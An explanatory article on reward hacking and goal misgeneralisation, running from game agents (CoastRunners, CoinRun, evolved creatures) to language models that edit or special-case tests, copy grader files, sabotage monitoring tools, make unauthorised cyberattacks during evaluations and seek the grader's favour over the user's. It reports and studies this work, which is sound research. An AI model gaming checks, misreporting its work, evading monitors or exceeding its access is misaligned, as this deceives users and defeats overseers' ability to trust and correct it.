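| 18 | 100 of 100 |

The policy fits in one short sentence, but a tree needs at least 18 questions to get every square right because it can't add. How short an explanation can be therefore depends on the language you write it in.

The Sokoban studies include a measured example of copying, though of only one part of a network and into simple formulas instead of a tree. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the last part of the network, which has about 800,000 weights and turns the plan into an action, with a much simpler one. They fitted a probe for each of the four actions, applied it at every square, and combined the results using the average, the maximum and the share of squares with a positive total. They then adjusted the combination on 3,000 levels to match the original network's choices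 as closely as possible.

The replacement has 135 weights. It chose the same action as the original 83% of the time in training and 77.9% of the time on new levels of medium difficulty. It solved 221 of 486 levels from another collection that were no larger than the training boards, so many of its different choices must have been harmless or repairable. If every one were fatal, such an agent would survive a 30-step level less than once in 1,000 attempts. The replacement also works on larger boards, which the original output layer can't accept, and it solved 64 of 484 levels that were both wider and taller than the training boards. Most of the agent is still a neural network, so only its final step became readable.

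The seven rules for king and rook against king trade speed for readability. They guarantee mate within 33 moves, while perfect play never needs more than 16.

Restricting a search to programs doesn't guarantee that the result will be clear. The evolved antenna came from a program of simple drawing commands, and reading that program doesn't show why the antenna works.

### Missing tools or no short explanation

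Some researchers think learned systems are opaque only because the tools to understand them don't exist yet. The Sokoban network supports this view. In 2019 it played as well as it does now, but people could describe only its behaviour. Researchers first read its plan with probes that combined dozens of activations, and later found that they could read much of it from single channels. With the right description, the network became simpler to explain, and a habit that had looked like a fault turned out to have a purpose.

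The opposing view is that some solutions have no short explanation for any tool to find. In one sense this is certainly true. An agent with four actions and 1,000 possible situations has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible policies, but there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits in any language, so almost no policy can have one. But training selects policies that work, and in a game with simple rules these may well share a simple method, as the five Sokoban networks do.

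The harder cases are correct results that are difficult to summarize, such as Tomar's proof for three-by-three matrices and most endgame tables. Both may have short explanations that nobody has found yet, and proving that they don't would be very hard.

The Sokoban network probably contains some of both. Its method for drawing routes can be described in a page and explains most of its long-term planning. The odd effects of moving an obstacle or the agent by one square may have a simple cause that nobody has found yet, or they may come from thousands of small adjustments that happened to raise the score in training. An engineer can already get a good answer about whether the agent can handle a longer corridor, but still has to run the network to find out exactly which box it will push next.

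## The boat race and the coin, two game agents that learned the wrong thing

The Sokoban agent walked in circles to gain time for planning. The boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) circled instead of finishing its race because circling scored more points. In another game, CoinRun, the score rewarded exactly what the designers wanted, but the agent still learned to do something else. Researchers discovered this only when they moved a coin.

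### Three targets in a lagoon

CoastRunners is a computer game in which boats race around a course. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats. But players earn points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a player with a high score would also be racing well, so they included the game in a set of racing games for measuring reinforcement learning systems.

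The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a large circle, timed to hit the targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It still scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally.

### Why circling is the right answer to the wrong question

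The agent's behaviour looks like a malfunction, but an exploit like this can be the correct solution to the problem as stated. Suppose that finishing pays 10 points once, after 10 steps, while a loop pays 3 points every 5 steps for ever. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the two are worth:

finishing = 10 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.0

looping = 3 × (0.99⁵ + 0.99¹⁰ + 0.99¹⁵ + …) = 3 × 0.99⁵ ÷ (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 58.2

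A perfect search would choose the loop. A poor one might never find the lagoon, and its boat would look better behaved.

Changing the discount doesn't help. If *x* is the discount over five steps, finishing is worth 10*x*² and looping is worth 3*x* ÷ (1 − *x*), so finishing is worth more only if *x*(1 − *x*) is more than 0.3, and it is never more than 0.25. Raising the prize for finishing from 10 points to about 65 would work. The designer could also end the game before step 20, which leaves time for only three laps, worth about 8.1.

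DeepMind (2020) uses the boat to illustrate a danger of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal as well as for reaching it. These extra rewards can change which policy is optimal unless they are potential-based. Potential-based rewards depend on changes in a number assigned to each situation, such as the boat's distance along the course. Ignoring discounting, a boat that gains three units earns 3 points and loses them if it drifts back, so circling back to where it started earns no points overall. With targets that reappear, the boat can earn points on every lap.

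OpenAI suggested other remedies. An agent could imitate people, who nearly always try to finish the race. People could judge its behaviour during training, or it could learn the usual goal of a racing game from many similar games. But this last approach might use a neural network to supply the score, and such a network can give high scores to behaviour that serves no sensible goal.

### Loopholes found by evolution

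OpenAI used reinforcement learning, but evolutionary algorithms find loopholes too. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe an agent, trained with an evolution strategy, that averaged 263,242 points in the Atari game Q\*bert, where the player hops between platforms. The agent completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. Instead of moving on to the second level, the game made the platforms blink and awarded close to a million points before time ran out. The researchers didn't know why. The trick failed in 22 of 30 test games with the same network, so about eight games account for nearly all of the average.

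Another evolved Q\*bert policy did not rely on a bug. The agent waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life, but the points for the kill were enough to earn a new one. It kept doing this instead of completing the level.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes of this kind from researchers. In one, Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them on how high they jumped. At first he measured the greatest height of the creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures became tall towers that never moved. He then measured how high the block that had started lowest got off the ground, which stopped the towers but could also be exploited. Some of the new creatures scored almost ten times as well as the earlier jumpers. When he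 watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked off, fell head first and swung its foot into the air.

Another anecdote is about GenProg, an evolutionary algorithm that repairs faulty programs and scores each candidate repair by the number of tests it passes. For a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and then it and the other programs in the population got perfect scores. This happened years before language models began to exploit tests of their code.

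Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions, so the stories don't show how often searches exploit their scores. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a more systematic study, in which researchers deliberately wrote imperfect scores for nine settings and found exploitation in five.

Lehman and colleagues explain that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. A creature that jumps needs a suitable body and well-timed movements, whereas a tower only needs to be tall. A search that starts from random candidates is therefore likely to find the tower first.

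### When a stand-in score is safe

All of these designers used a score they could calculate as a stand-in for what they wanted. Skalse and colleagues asked when this is safe, and gave what they call the first formal definition of reward hacking. Suppose there is a true score, which measures what the designer wants. The stand-in is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

true score of π > true score of π′, but stand-in score of π < stand-in score of π′

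A search could move from π to π′ and improve the stand-in, yet end up with something worse. Ties don't count as disagreements.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true score is one point for each room cleaned. The designer wants a simpler score and leaves out one or two rooms.

| Score | Attic only | Bedroom and kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| True score, all three rooms count | 1 | 2 |
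| Stand-in, attic and bedroom count | 1 | 1 |
| Stand-in, only the attic counts | 1 | 0 |

The stand-in that counts only the attic is hackable because it gives a higher score to the robot that cleans less. The one that counts two rooms gives both robots the same score here, and it never reverses the true order for the other combinations of rooms.

The two-room stand-in stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Compare a robot that cleans only the kitchen with one that rolls a die, cleans the whole house on a six, and otherwise does nothing. The kitchen robot's true score is 1, while the die roller's is 3 × 1/6 = 0.5 on average. Under the stand-in, the kitchen robot gets 0 and the die roller averages 2 × 1/6, or about 0.33, so the worse robot scores higher.

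Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment of the kind they study. If the robot can use any random policy, an unhackable stand-in must either rank all policies exactly as the true score does or give every policy the same value, which makes it useless for training.

The simplest version of the proof works like the die, by mixing the best policy with the worst, here cleaning everything and cleaning nothing. Cleaning everything a third of the time matches the kitchen robot on the true score, and never cleaning matches it on the stand-in. Cleaning everything with any probability between zero and a third, such as one sixth, is therefore worse than the kitchen robot on the true score and better on the stand-in. This is avoided only if the two matching proportions are equal for every policy, in which case both scores rank all policies in the same order. The proof is harder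 for policies that can't remember a die roll, but the result is the same. The problem also remains if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the stand-in.

If there are only finitely many policies, as with the robot that can't act randomly, there is always a useful stand-in for the true reward that can't be hacked. But neural networks usually choose their actions with some randomness, so this guarantee rarely helps in practice.

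The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because its definition of hackability counts every disagreement, however unlikely a search is to encounter it. For example, a robot might solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Its dishwashing score is hackable because it would not reward that, but this is hardly a reason to worry. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

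*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states a later definition, by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, that instead compares the result of training with ordinary behaviour. The stand-in must first be a reasonable target, which means it correlates with the true score under some reference policy. It is hackable if the policy that scores best on the stand-in gets a lower true score than the reference policy.

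CoastRunners seems to fit this well. Among players trying to win, those who hit more targets probably also get further round the course. The circling boat gets an excellent stand-in score but races worse than an ordinary player. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) recommends balancing the stand-in score against staying close to the reference behaviour, and reports that this worked better than existing methods.

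### Better at first, then worse

A stand-in can be useful up to a point and harmful beyond it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this for language models trained with human feedback. In this training, people compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Its prediction then serves as the score.

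Asking people about every change to the model would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion weights, which they called the gold model. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, and then optimised a language model against one of the smaller ones. The experiment used the gold model's score to measure whether the answers were really improving.

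They optimised either with reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the program keeps the one the small reward model likes most. They measured how far this moved the answers from those of the original model by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The gold score *R* followed these curves:

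best-of-*n*: *R* = *d* × (α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d* × (α − β ln *d*)

The constant α determines how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly it is pulled back down. Each method has its own constants. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-*n* gives:

| Answers to choose from (*n*) | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | about 1 | 0.75 |
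| 148 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Choosing the best of 148 answers works better here than choosing the best of 22,000, and with 24 million the improvement is gone. The small reward model's score generally keeps rising, so it doesn't reveal this decline. On the reinforcement learning curve, the improvement shrinks more gradually after its peak and reaches zero at about 2.7 times the peak's distance, compared with twice for best-of-*n*.

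Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it with up to 60,000. Testing a formula beyond the original data gives better evidence than fitting a curve to points the researchers have already seen.

Random errors in the small reward model explain only part of the result. Suppose its score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores 2 points above average will then have a gold score only 1 point above average, because half of its advantage is luck. But an answer with a higher score is still better on average, so this kind of noise can't make quality fall.

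Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length. Optimisation then lengthens answers past the point where extra length helps.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality declined less, and more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Penalizing the KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. The gold model stood in for human judges, so the experiment doesn't capture the problem that people may choose answers that only look good.

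*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality, and the reinforcement learning curve fitted the results well. A curve with *d*² in place of the logarithm fitted about equally well, so the general shape is more certain than the exact formula.

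Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the largest KL divergence allowed, the achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of ln *M* and *K*)

The logarithm appears because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers. In the paper's model, answer quality follows a bell curve, so the best of *N* draws is only about √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations above the average. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion weights and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

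According to this rule, letting the model move further stops helping once *K* reaches about ln *M*. More data helps, but very slowly. When data is the limit, doubling the improvement requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, so a team with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion.

### The coin that moved

An agent can also learn the wrong thing from a score that is right, so better stand-ins can't prevent every failure of this kind. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the coin, which ends the level, and no points for anything else.

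During training, the coin was always at the right end of each level, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, so memorising a few routes wouldn't have been enough. For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

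Counting coins can hide this failure, because an agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In a similar experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the difference of 3.63 percentage points may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

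In a related comparison, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent missed the coin less often than an agent would miss an invisible one, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat.

The agent may have learned to run to the right, or it may have learned to go to the wall at the end, since the coin had always been beside it. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it passed through and kept moving right.

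The agent's value function, trained alongside the policy, gave its highest values at the wall, just before the agent passed through. Whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. So neither the policy, which had learned to go right, nor the value function, which had learned to value the wall, had learned much about the coin.

### Two per cent of the levels

Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin was always in the rightmost 20% of the level during training. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere.

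A rough calculation shows how little the score has to change. Suppose two agents never die, and one goes for the coin while the other just runs right, hitting a randomly placed coin 55% of the time. If the coin is always at the end, both average 10 points, so the reward doesn't distinguish them during training. If the coin is placed randomly in 2% of the levels, the agent that goes for the coin still averages 10, while the runner averages 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5.5 = 9.91. The difference is less than 1%, but the agent that goes for the coin always has the higher average.

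A little variety in training is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in mazes, with the cheese always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the agents still relied on the location until the region was quite large.

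*CoinRun* reports that another method made the agent go for the coin. The agent kept learning, without rewards, in levels where the coin had been moved. This method requires examples of the new situations, so it doesn't help with situations nobody has thought of.

### Skill without the intended goal

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from an ordinary loss of skill, such as an agent getting stuck on the first obstacle. The CoinRun agent kept its skill but used it to pursue the wrong goal. In an agent that can do real damage, this could be more dangerous than a loss of skill.

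They also propose measuring the difference by comparing two explanations of the agent's path: that it is heading for some goal, or that it is following fixed reactions to what is in front of it. They tested this on paths they had constructed in a small grid. The probability of the goal explanation was 99.99% for a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 6.7% for one that wandered at random unless it hit a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun they relied on tests like the permeable wall.

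### A wrong score and an ambiguous one

The score in CoastRunners was wrong. Training the boat on more courses would not have helped if they also had targets worth circling, and a better search might only have found a higher-scoring way to circle. CoinRun's score was correct, but in the training levels, heading for the coin and moving to the right earned the same reward. Any sensible rewrite of the score would also have rewarded both equally, so the levels had to change instead.

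The two failures also have to be detected differently. The boat's score was excellent, so someone had to watch the boat to notice the problem. Watching the CoinRun agent during training would have revealed nothing, because it did the right thing in every level. Its score dropped only in levels with the coin somewhere else, so a designer would have to think of moving the coin to find the problem.

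But the behaviour alone doesn't show which mistake the designer made. If the designer had rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand end of the level, it would also have run past the coin.

### Did the agents do what they were told?

It is fair to say that the boat agent did nothing wrong, because it did what it was told. OpenAI asked for points and got them, but mistakenly assumed that earning points meant racing. Knowing who was responsible doesn't help a designer write a safe score, though, and Krcah's second attempt at measuring a jump shows that correcting a known mistake may not be enough.

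Taken literally, the claim is wrong for the CoinRun agent, which got points for collecting coins but ran past them and scored less than it could have. The agent did do what its training rewarded, since it never saw the rule behind the score and its training levels rewarded going right just as much as going to the coin. But those levels were consistent with several goals, including going to the coin, going right and going to the wall, and the policy and the value function learned different ones from the same games. Knowing that an agent does what its training rewarded is therefore not enough to predict what it will do when those goals require different actions.

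Sometimes there is no right answer. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a maze containing a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to get there. Nothing in its training had determined whether colour or shape mattered.

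## Language models that pass the tests without doing the work

The CoinRun agent could get full reward by running right because the coin was always at the right end. Something similar can happen when AI companies train language models to write programs and reward them for passing automatic tests, because some programs pass the tests without doing the job. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that many models write such programs, at rates that vary enormously with the model, the task and the instructions.

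### Rewarding code that passes its tests

Researchers call this training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For programming, it works like this:

1. The computer gives the model a task with a set of tests. Each test has an input and the output that a correct program should produce.
2. The model writes several answers. A reasoning model first works through the problem at length in writing.
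3. The computer runs each program. One that passes every test gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0.
4. A policy-gradient method such as GRPO makes the rewarded answers more likely.

In longer tasks, the model reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps before the tests run. Nobody has to read the code, so developers can train on far more tasks than people could grade.

The developers want code that works for every input, but they can only test some inputs, so they use the test results as a stand-in score. Suppose the task is to write a function that decides whether a number is prime, and four tests check that it returns "yes" for 7 and 13 and "no" for 8 and 21.

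| What the function does | Tests passed | Correct answers for 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| tries every possible divisor | 4 of 4 | 100 |
| answers "yes" if neither 2 nor 3 divides the number | 4 of 4 | 88 |
| answers "yes" for 7 and 13 only | 4 of 4 | 77 |

The second function is a real but incorrect attempt at the task. The third contains only the expected answers, and it gets 77 numbers right because most numbers up to 100 aren't prime. All three earn a reward of 1, so training makes them all more likely.

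The result of training then depends partly on what the model tends to write at the start. Suppose it solves a hard task properly in 2% of attempts and just lists the tests' expected answers in 10%. If training raises both rates in the same proportion until every attempt passes, five out of six attempts will list the answers without solving the task.

### Tests that contradict the task

Passing a test doesn't show how the model passed it. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) solved this problem by writing tests that no correct program can pass. For example, they might change the test for 7 to expect "no". They told the models to follow the task description, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted it, so a model whose program passes has almost certainly broken the instructions.

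ImpossibleBench changes the tests of two existing benchmarks, using 103 short but difficult programming problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 real bugs in large software projects from SWE-bench. One version of each task changes a single expected result, and the other keeps the original test and adds one that contradicts it.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed result, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with a changed result. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. The average for all eight models was 38%, or 33% if they could submit only once.

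Models from different companies exploited the tests in different ways. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. The OpenAI models used a wider mix of methods, including special cases like the list of primes.

A test can be a better guide to what a user wants than a written description. The instructions remove most of the ambiguity about which to follow, but Zhong and colleagues admit that in at least one case the model may have misunderstood the task. The benchmark also measures what models do when they can't pass honestly, so it doesn't show how often they take shortcuts in ordinary work.

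### Shortcuts when an honest solution exists

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could solve honestly, such as cleaning data, searching logs or speeding up a program. It recorded everything each model did and graded correctness and exploitation separately. In one case, o3 found the answers in a file meant for the grader and copied them. Its output was correct, but the run still counted as an exploit.

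Nine of the 13 models are in the table. The harder variants had more data, tighter limits and additional checks, but the same shortcuts.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
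| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

With this many trials, a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. Some of the smallest figures are also puzzling, because the paper lists rates as low as 0.3%, but with the sample sizes Thaman describes, a single exploit in one family of tasks would come to about 1%. The large differences between models therefore deserve more weight than the exact numbers.

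All 13 models took shortcuts more often on the harder variants, where a typical honest solution took 23 steps instead of 12. Thaman concludes that shortcuts become attractive when the honest solution is long by comparison.

Zhong and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their study, models exploited the impossible tests more often when the original task was easy. But no legitimate solution could pass those tests, so the task's difficulty mainly affected how hard it was to exploit them. A model may need to understand a complicated project even to find a shortcut. Both results fit the idea that exploitation depends on how easy the shortcut is compared with the alternative, as with the simulated creatures that grew tall instead of learning to jump.

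### Before and after reinforcement learning

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero were trained from the same base model. V3's later training relied mainly on examples of good answers, and its exploit rate was 0.6%. R1-Zero was trained further with reinforcement learning, and its rate was 13.9%. This suggests that reinforcement learning increases exploitation, but Thaman points out that the two models' later training differed in other ways too.

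Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of models, each before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. They used eight settings, most of which didn't involve programming. In one, the model works in sales and can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, it has to complete several written tasks, but one of the files is empty, and it can either make up an answer or report the problem.

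The exploit rate rose in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest rise was in a pair whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. Part of the increase is probably due to greater skill, since some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything.

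Letting a model reason for longer had a smaller effect. All six models tested exploited more with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning.

Similar behaviour occurs in ordinary use. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a study in which the research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions for models overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. In one collection, nearly 2% of sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

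### Asking a model not to exploit the tests

In June 2025, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, added different instructions to a task to test whether a model would stop cheating if told not to cheat. Rogero reproduces the results.

| Added instruction | Attempts with an exploit |
|---|---|
| none | 80% |
| use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| do not cheat | 80% |
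| do not reward hack | 70% |
| the work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

All the figures are multiples of 5%, so they may come from as few as 20 attempts each. In that case, 70% and 80% differ by only two attempts, so the table doesn't show that asking for the intended method made things worse. Still, none of the instructions helped much. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a smaller check, also found that o3 often exploited the tasks even when told not to.

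More specific instructions can work much better. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, Zhong and colleagues lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by changing the wording of the prompt. In the loosest version, they asked the model to follow the description, pass all the tests and leave them unmodified. In the strictest, they told it to stop if it found a faulty test, explain the fault and not shape the code to fit the test. The same change lowered o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. On the SWE-bench tasks, however, a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

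Letting a model stop without solving the task can also reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a SWE-bench task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that such an option greatly reduced cheating by models from OpenAI and xAI, but it had no effect or slightly increased cheating by the other models.

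Forbidding the particular exploit in each setting nearly eliminated invalid sales but made less difference in the coding tasks. Outside an experiment, a user rarely knows which exploit to forbid.

### Do abler models exploit more?

The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models exploit tests more. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally do, although the newer Claude models did so less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Rogero, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, also found that more capable models exploited more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models exploited less. In Thaman's results, the two models that solved the most tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3, had exploit rates of 0% and 11.8%.

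These results may conflict because a more capable model can find more exploits but also needs them less, since it solves more tasks honestly. Training matters too, because two equally capable models may have been rewarded very differently for taking shortcuts. Comparing models from several companies mixes these effects.

Exploiting the tests also makes a model's ability harder to measure. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 50, passes 20 by exploiting the tests, and fails 30. Its success rate is 70% if exploits count as successes and 50% if they count as failures. Excluding them gives 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, but this assumes that the model would have solved the excluded tasks at the same rate, and those may have been the hardest ones.

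METR found in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited METR's software tasks more often than any other public model tested with the same setup. The model's measured ability depended on how METR scored those attempts, and METR did not consider the result robust.

The same month, Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a version of SWE-bench. The reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. This figure is a rough estimate because it comes from a company and relies on a model's judgement, but it suggests that a benchmark score can be a poor guide to programming skill.

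### What a model learns from successful exploits

A model may learn a narrow trick from an exploit, or a more general habit. In 2024, Anthropic researchers studied this in a controlled setting and found that models trained on simple exploits could go on to tamper with their own reward.

In November 2025 the company reported that a model which had learned to exploit its programming tasks also became much more likely to deceive people, interfere with monitoring and sabotage safety research. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, when researchers asked the model to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened version of a tool for detecting misbehaviour. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation, but not in programming tasks.

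A later study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), found a narrower effect. Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments that they knew it could exploit. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to avoid safety monitoring. But they found no evidence that it sabotaged research, tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current task.

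Researchers called the model Hacker-Opus. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model when a request had nothing to do with grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. Its behaviour changed if researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. Astral Codex Ten contrasts this with a 2025 experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code began giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects.

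Anthropic did not find similarly dangerous behaviour in its released models or in Hacker-Opus before this training, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026). The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the exploitable tasks caused the change. However, Anthropic deliberately chose bad environments for this training, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a few flawed tasks do in normal training. Anthropic also says that exploitation during training isn't the only cause of such behaviour.

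In July 2026, during an evaluation, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, and on several other organisations. METR concluded in August that the models seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

### The grader or the user

A model trained on thousands of graded tasks may learn to do what the user wants, or it may learn to do what it predicts the grader will reward. Researchers call the second reward-seeking. In most tasks both lead to the same answer, much as heading for the coin and heading for the end of the level led to the same place during training in CoinRun.

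Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, separated them. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while the user prefers ordinary loops. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

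grader gap = share of comprehensions from the first copy − share from the second copy

If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the user's preference would have a negative gap. If reading about comprehensions made the model use them more, both copies' rates would rise equally and the gap would not change.

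The grader gap tended to grow across versions of o3 saved at later and later stages of a reinforcement learning run. The gap stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and OpenAI's leadership, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

They checked the method on the open model gpt-oss-120b and on a version of it that another group had trained to exploit its rewards. The average gap was 33 points for the original and 86 points for the modified version.

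The experiments also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool, but then couldn't finish without it. In some documents, the grader rewarded finishing at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In others, these preferences were reversed. The description of the grader affected whether the model kept its promise much more late in training than it had earlier. A model influenced in this way could do well on a test of honesty because it expects honesty to be rewarded, and then behave differently elsewhere.

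These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the result may not apply to the released model. Højmark and colleagues also distinguish reward-seeking from exploitation. A model can skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering the grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well when it expects good behaviour to be rewarded.

CoinRun's training levels favoured neither goal, but an incorrect programming test rewards only programs that satisfy the grader, so every flawed task favours following the grader over the user. ITmedia reports that when Anthropic reviewed its training environments in 2026, more than 10% had problems such as exploits, broken tasks or wrong settings.

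### Tasks that are harder to exploit

The most direct remedy is to improve the tests. In the prime number example, suppose the developers keep the tests hidden and choose each number at random from 1 to 100. The function that lists 7 and 13 has a 77% chance of passing one such test, but only about a 0.5% chance of passing 20 in a row. The function that checks only for divisibility by 2 and 3 still has about an 8% chance of passing all 20, so hidden tests can miss an honest mistake.

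In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests from the models reduced exploitation to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored their performance and stopped them from editing the tests, but they could still write code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

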